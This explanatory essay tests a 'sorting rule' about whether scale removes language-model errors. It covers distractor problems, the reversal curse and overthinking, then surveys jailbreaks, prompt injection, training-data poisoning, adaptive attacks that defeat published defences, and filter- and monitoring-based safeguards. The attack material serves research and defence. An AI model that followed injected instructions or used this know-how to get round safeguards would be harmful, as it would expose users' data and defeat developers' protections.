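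School arithmetic is common in training and easy to check, so the rule predicts that this error will fade. How completely it fades depends on how well training carries over to new irrelevant sentences, because there are endless ways to write one. The prediction held on the original test, GSM-IC. Gema and colleagues chose its most confusing problems, and the three 2025 models they tested kept high accuracy whether they reasoned briefly or at length. Since the length made little difference, better training probably mattered more than extra reasoning at the time of use. The results don't separate the effect of training from that of size.

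The error persisted in less familiar settings. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8, and adding two irrelevant details lowered accuracy by about 20%. Bangla probably makes up a small share of these models' training text, so this result fits the rule too. The content of the extra sentences might also matter. *DAGGER* (2026) argues that a model can use superficial clues to filter out a random sentence, but not one about people and objects already in the problem.

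### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Suppose a model's training text mentions a painting only once, in the sentence "The painter of *Grey Harbour* is Ines Moreau". The model may learn to answer "Who painted *Grey Harbour*?" but fail on "What did Ines Moreau paint?" Researchers call this the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023.

Some swapped sentences are unfair tests because they don't follow from the original. For example, "Every violin is an instrument" doesn't imply that every instrument is a violin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a failure only when the answer to the reversed question follows from the original fact.

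The failure probably occurs because most language models learn to predict the next word from the words before it. The sentence about *Grey Harbour* trains the model to produce "Ines Moreau" after the painting's name, but not the painting's name after "Ines Moreau".

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this with controlled facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Models that had learned how the two directions of a relation correspond still failed on reversed questions. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions, so the failures came from word order rather than from not understanding the relation. The study also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text left to right, have less trouble with reversal.

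The rule predicts that larger models should answer questions in either direction about famous facts, because the training data states those facts many times in both orders. They should still fail to reverse a fact that appears once, in one order, because they have no example of the reverse to learn from, and learning to reverse one fact doesn't seem to help with the next. The controlled experiments support this explanation, but they don't show how often the best 2026 models still fail on obscure facts, so the prediction about scale remains unconfirmed.

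Training on both orders clearly helps. Reasoning might help a little, since a model could think of several paintings and recall who painted each, but this works only if *Grey Harbour* is among them. A search tool should help more, because if it finds the original sentence, the model only has to read the answer.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning was one of the main ways developers improved language models in 2025, but Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where it makes models perform worse. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, adds irrelevant numbers, and asks how many objects there are, so the correct answer is always two.

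One prompt gives the model a board game and a video game to count. It adds a 13% chance that they are imported, a friend's guess that there are at most 38 games, and a hint that the total is even. Claude Opus 4 answered "2" without extended reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 26 because 13 × 2 is even and below 38.

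Over the whole test, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on prompts with five irrelevant statements when it chose its own reasoning length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable.

Gema and colleagues measured the effect of longer reasoning in two ways, each with a different weakness. In one, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so the length might not cause the errors. In the other, they told the model to use its whole reasoning budget, which could suggest to it that an easy question is hard. On logic puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer answers when they chose the length themselves, but four of them improved when asked for more reasoning.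 The evidence is better for the counting task, because the Claude models got worse with longer reasoning under both methods, and also when the prompt said they needn't use the whole budget.

Familiar wording can cause the same problem. In one question, models were told that a room of people had a 50.7% chance of including two who share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. They often tried to solve the well-known birthday puzzle instead. Adding more distracting sentences helped o3, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognise. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases hardly affected the models.

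The rule predicts no lasting difficulty with counting two objects, and the models were nearly perfect with little reasoning. But errors returned when the models used more computation to answer, which the rule doesn't predict. One could defend the rule by saying that training on hard maths problems teaches models that every number matters, so a trivial question with many numbers is rare in training. That may well be true, but the rule becomes very hard to refute if people can redefine the situation after seeing the result.

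Some of these errors have simple fixes. In another task, models predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 gave too little weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and too much to sleep and stress. It no longer did this when it was shown examples of students with their actual grades. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that audio models also got worse with longer reasoning until the researchers trained the reasoning process itself.

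Factual questions are different, because a model can't deduce a name it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning didn't reliably help on such questions. The rule predicts this for obscure facts.

### Simple errors in 2026

In a question that spread online in early 2026, someone wants their car washed at a place 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The person who posted the question tried four chatbots, and all of them recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and most said to walk, according to *BrainBench* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among those that had trouble.

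*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the stated distance, which draws the model's attention away from the unstated need to bring the car. The mistake resembles those in Memo Trap, because "walk" is good advice for almost every other 50-metre trip. Training therefore does little to teach a model the exception, and the rule predicts that size alone will remove such errors slowly.

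Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer the question, but not reliably. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts when the prompt made it reason through the situation in fixed steps. When the same steps were part of a longer prompt from a real product, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one version of the longer prompt and six of 20 with another. Newer models may do better, but developers could also have trained them on this question, so new questions of the same kind would be a fairer test.

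Reading analog clocks is a plainer example, since nobody designed clocks to be confusing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best model's accuracy as 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. The same method works for nearly every clock, and a program could generate millions of labelled pictures. But captions on ordinary photos of clocks probably seldom give the exact time. If so, the rule predicts slow progress from scale and fast progress from training on the generated pictures.

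The most recent evidence is about consistency. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test from December 2026 that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. This standard is strict, because a model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. So the remaining failures could be occasional slips on questions that the model nearly always gets right, which would fit the rule. They could also come from a few kinds of easy question that the model consistently gets wrong, which would count against the rule if those questions are common in training.

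## Language models under deliberate attack

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or an email. A model that follows these instructions might send its user's private files to a stranger. The most useful jailbreaks for an attacker are universal, meaning they work on a wide range of harmful requests.

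The sorting rule predicts that scale alone won't remove either weakness. This is hard to test on commercial models, because each new one tends to be larger, better trained and better defended than the last. Researchers can change one of these factors at a time in open models.

### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of open models. The Pythia models range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, so they give a fairly clean test of the effect of size. The Qwen2.5 models the team used have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and are newer and much more capable. Two members of the team, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, had worked on the KataGo attacks.

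The team trained most of these models to choose between two answers. The six tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and comparing the lengths of two words. It's easy to tell whether an attack on such a task has worked. Even the smallest Pythia model recognised ordinary spam 98% of the time. The team counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look easier to attack than it was.

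The study used three automated attacks. The weakest relies on random trial and error, while the two stronger ones, GCG and BEAST, search for inputs that work.

Larger models resisted the GCG attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, it worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. The benefit of size was even less clear in the Qwen2.5 family. Running the attack longer raised its success rate smoothly at every model size.

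So the rule's prediction mostly held, but the rule doesn't explain why size alone made a large difference on the film reviews. Perhaps larger models learn what a positive review is so thoroughly from ordinary text that they can apply that knowledge to attacked reviews, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The team also gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5's chat models, and here resistance rose steadily with model size. But those models had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it.

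Results from a public attack contest support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from its Agent Security Challenge. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The rule predicts a weak link like this. However, companies also put different amounts of work into safety, and those differences could hide a real benefit from capability. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

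*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining compute tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also plant a weakness during training. In data poisoning, they publish documents that developers might collect as training text, and these teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

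AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that poisoning a model's training text took a nearly constant number of documents, whatever the size of the model. Larger models usually learn from more text, so the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of it, but that share hardly affected whether the attack worked. AISI concluded that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

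Suppose an attack takes 500 documents. That is one in 20,000 in a collection of ten million and one in 20 million in a collection of ten billion, but the attacker writes 500 either way. The larger collection may even make the attack easier, since developers can't check it as carefully.

This fits the simple model of rare variants, which assumed that a program needs a fixed number of examples to learn something, however much else it learns. That assumption helped developers because more training eventually supplied enough examples, but here it means that an attacker can plant a behaviour with the same number of examples however much clean text the model trains on. The rule predicts that scale won't remove the planted behaviour, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so gives the model no reason to unlearn the response. That prediction was correct, although the rule was based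 on mistakes that nobody had planted, so poisoning is an unusual case for it.

### Adversarial training and the offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then trained their models to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 newly attacked examples to a growing collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. They also made the attack stronger each round.

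On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly stayed the same or improved. The training also took little compute. On the spam task, adversarial training with only 0.001% as much compute as the original training cut the success rate from 50% to less than 10% at the same attack budget.

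Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level of resistance, but they used more compute overall because each example took more compute to process. For instance, if a model with ten times as many parameters needs half as many examples, its training still takes about five times as much compute.

The team also measured carry-over, the third condition of the sorting rule. Models that had trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, and size made little difference. When the team moved the attack slightly within the input, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the team moved it further, no model resisted reliably.

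This partly supports the objection that much larger networks might learn more general lessons than KataGo did. Size did improve carry-over here, but not to every variant, and an attacker would choose the variants that training didn't cover. Larger models also gained less than small ones when the team trained them on the random attack and tested them on GCG.

To compare attack with defence, the team asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Call this A, and call the compute spent on adversarial training D. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly on a line,

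log A = s · log D + b,

which means that A is proportional to D^s. The slope s shows how fast the attacker's costs rise as the defender spends more. If s is 1, doubling D also doubles A. If s is 0.5, the attacker can match a fourfold rise in defence compute with a twofold rise, because 4^0.5 = 2. A hundredfold rise in defence compute then requires only a tenfold rise from the attacker.

The slope was below 1 for every model size the team studied, so attackers could keep up while increasing their compute more slowly than defenders did. It was even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the model hadn't trained against.

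The slope doesn't show whether attackers or defenders spend more in total, since that also depends on b. A is the cost of attacking a single input, while D is the cost of a defence that protects every user. Making an attack ten times as expensive achieves very little if it costs one cent, but might stop nearly everyone if it already costs a million dollars.

Larger models also shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a developer uses 100 times as much compute for adversarial training. Attacks then need ten times as much compute. If moving to a larger model multiplies that by another 20, the attacker needs 200 times as much compute as before, a larger increase than the defender's. Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually gain the advantage in this way if the trend continues.

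That would be good news, and it is consistent with the rule, because adversarial training adds data aimed at the weakness. But concluding it would mean extrapolating far beyond the evidence, which comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters, simple tasks and automated attacks.

### The record of image classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers have a longer history. These classifiers have beaten people at labelling photographs from the large ImageNet collection for about a decade, yet changes too small for a person to notice still fool them. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

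More data and larger networks have both made image classifiers more robust, and larger-scale adversarial training has helped further. In the best result that Zaremba and colleagues cite, a network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 71% of attacked ones, more than ten percentage points better than earlier work. The attack still turned about 15% of the network's correct answers into wrong ones.

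The attacker in that test could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. People can attack a language model in many more ways, and the developers in that test knew the limit in advance. Howe and colleagues cite two studies that worked out how robustness grows with compute in image classifiers, and both concluded that scale isn't a full solution. These results fit the rule, since larger networks and more data reduced the weakness without removing it, although most of the results are older than the rule.

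Why would such a weakness last so long? Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest that it can come from the way networks save space. A network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in its internal activity. If it has more features than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. When it reads feature j, it gets

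a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over the other features i,

where a is how active a feature is and v_j · v_i is how much two directions overlap. The sum is interference from unrelated features.

Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary picture might fully activate three of them, which adds 0.15 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a real cat would.

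In small artificial networks, the attacks found by search closely matched those this theory predicts. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% when the networks arranged their features alike. Real image classifiers showed similar patterns. Stevinson and colleagues say that interference is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause.

If this explanation is right, training is unlikely to fix the problem, because ordinary pictures rarely activate so many unrelated features at once. A larger network could represent the same features with less overlap, but it might represent more features instead.

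### Reasoning time compared with search in Go

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, and didn't train them against the attacks in the study.

Reasoning helped a lot when the task had a clear right answer. In one test, an attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer to a maths problem. In another, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained injected instructions. For a given attacker budget, the attacks' success rate usually fell as the model reasoned for longer, often to almost zero.

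This is much better than the result in Go, where KataGo still lost most of its games to the original cyclic adversary even with its longest searches. This is probably because a model can work out 48 × 37 from scratch, and nothing an attacker writes will change the answer. The rule's second condition concerns what computation can find during training, so it gives no firm basis for a forecast here, but the Go evidence alone would have suggested a much smaller benefit.

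When handling harmful requests, the models became steadily more robust to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks as they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that could learn from up to 25 attempts, and this attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. The rule predicts this difference between fixed and adaptive attacks.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result more to ambiguity than to a lack of robustness. Much of the information also has legitimate uses, so an answer might help the attacker without breaking the developer's policy. This is a fair point about the test, but real attackers can choose ambiguous requests too.

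Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the team then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

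The highest level of reasoning doubled the work needed to find an attack and halved the success rate of old attacks. That is useful, but 23 attempts is not many for an attacker to make. The improvement looks more like KataGo's slow progress than like the results on maths problems.

Later studies found limits to the benefit of extra reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when an attack resembles something in the model's training data, so it helps most in models that are already robust. If so, reasoning strengthens the effect of adversarial training but can't replace it.

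*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, provided the attacker can't see the reasoning. (Tong Wu is not the Wu who developed KataGo.) When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Companies can hide their models' reasoning, but Wu and Xiang point out that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that models that use tools while they reason may be vulnerable even if it stays hidden.

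### Defences that stopped only fixed attacks

The clearest parallel to KataGo's first repairs is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Those rates came from fixed lists of old attacks or from automated attacks that were too weak or too general. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and set a large compute budget.

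| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against one |
| A hidden check for tampering | 2 | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

MetaSecAlign, one of the training-based defences, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test and 96% of the adaptive ones. Similarly, KataGo's repaired network beat the original adversary but lost nearly half its games to a retrained one. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the hidden checks, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

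The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the defences and scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence can therefore do well against a strong automated attacker and still fail against people.

The rule correctly predicted that the defences would succeed against fixed attacks and fail against adaptive ones. This was a fairly easy test, though, because many of the defences were academic projects or simple additions to existing models, and Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked each one on its own. They also set out to learn whether they could beat the defences, not how much effort that would take. They acknowledge that a filter is still useful if it stops careless attackers.

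They don't think adversarial training is hopeless either. In image classifiers, it gave real protection, at least against the kind of attack used in training, when developers kept generating new attacks against the current network. Training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't give this protection.

### How long an expert needs

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of such tests with most of the leading labs, Davies also reports success against every frontier model, but says dedicated engineering has made jailbreaking much harder.

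AISI's best example compares two systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For the second, the expert had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The times in 2026 don't show another increase of that size. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours.

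These figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier ones concern biology, where companies' defenses are especially strong, and the later ones concern hacking. GPT-5.6's testers also had extensive inside access that ordinary attackers lack. Still, the rule predicted that adaptive attackers would keep succeeding with more effort, which is roughly what happened.

Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate most of the search, the important factors are how much compute it takes and whether the developer detects it.

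### Attack success in the newest models

The developers' own tests show faster progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Separately, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The figures for Anthropic's models come from Digital Applied (2026), which took them from Anthropic's June system card. Lower numbers are better in this table.

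| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak requests not refused | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Success of injections in OpenAI's automated test | Previous result: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Chance that at least one of 15 injections works, Gray Swan test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Success of adaptive injections during coding | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 0.41% |

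Failures fell by a factor of about 3 to 18. The benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public arenas. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, although its overall resistance to attacks was broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. According to Anthropic, the smaller Sonnet 5 also resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6.

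The 18-fold drop is only weak evidence against the forecast that ordinary errors would fall much faster than the success rate of adaptive attacks, because OpenAI's automated test uses GPT-Red, the attacking model whose method it also used to train Astra's defences. The improvement was much smaller on Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside the company. Those attacks were a fixed selection, so this test doesn't show how often attacks succeed when people adapt them to Astra either.

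An attacker who can try many times can have a good chance of success even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If each injection had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about 88% in 1,000. At 3.77% per injection, the chance would be about 98% in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may resist every attack in one situation and fail repeatedly in another. But a persistent attacker cares most about the situations where the model fails most often, and an average can hide those.

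Newer models don't always resist attacks better, either. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse. Grading errors explained part of the decline, but some of it appeared to be real.

### Where the improvement came from

The sorting rule concerns scale alone, so it matters how much of this progress came from larger models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's gains to new robustness training. The jailbreak tests in the system card left out the filters OpenAI uses in its products, so those gains came from the model itself. But they could come partly from a larger or more capable model learning more from the same safety training, as in the experiments by Howe and colleagues. The published comparison can't separate this effect from that of the new training.

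AISI provides a better comparison because it attacked the same model on different topics. Experts needed much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. Model size can't explain the difference. Developers often add extra protection for biology, but biological misuse may also be easier to block without refusing legitimate requests.

Filters and monitoring account for much of the progress that AISI reports. Filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, check conversations as they happen and can block a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the main model. Through slower monitoring, a company can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, close the attacker's account and repair the weakness. A test that measures only whether one answer was harmful misses most of the benefit of this slower monitoring.

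These layers offer less protection for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and cheaply undo the model's refusal training, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. AISI has found much less progress in defending such models, even though they have become far more capable.

These results fit the rule. The large gains in robustness came with work aimed at resisting attacks. Where that work was missing or easy to remove, greater capability didn't make up for it.

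### Is defence winning?

There is a serious argument that language models are becoming harder to attack. An expert once needed ten minutes to break a leading system, and well-defended ones now take hours. Astra also improved against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from such an attacker. Another used attackers that adapted over several turns and were, according to OpenAI, quite different from those in training. KataGo's repairs carried over much less well to new rings. If language models' defenses keep carrying over to new attacks, developers won't have to find every variant of an attack before they can stop it.

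Defenders also don't need a perfect model. Suppose 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past the model, and a filter misses 5% of those. Then about one attempt in 235 gets through, and an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts is easier to notice. Most people who want to misuse a model have neither expert skills nor inside access. Even a defence that eventually fails can delay misuse of a new capability, and AISI argues that society can use that time to prepare.

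Howe and colleagues' results add a reason to expect further progress. If adversarial training works better on larger models, companies that keep increasing both model size and adversarial training could make attacks impractical for almost everyone.

The argument is convincing for casual attackers but less so for determined ones. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the filter assumes they fail independently, but an attacker can look for an input that gets past both. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 got past both and took six hours of work. An expert who succeeds can also share the result, so other attackers may not need the same skill.

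Astra's results against unfamiliar attackers are more of a challenge to the rule, but they don't refute it, since OpenAI trained the model to resist attacks. They do suggest that what a language model learns from one attack can carry over to others better than it did between rings in Go. A fair test would give outside experts and newly trained attackers access to the finished model and a budget like those of the attackers who beat earlier systems. If they needed months instead of hours to break it, a forecast about scale alone would matter much less in practice, because companies rarely scale their models without also training them to resist attacks.
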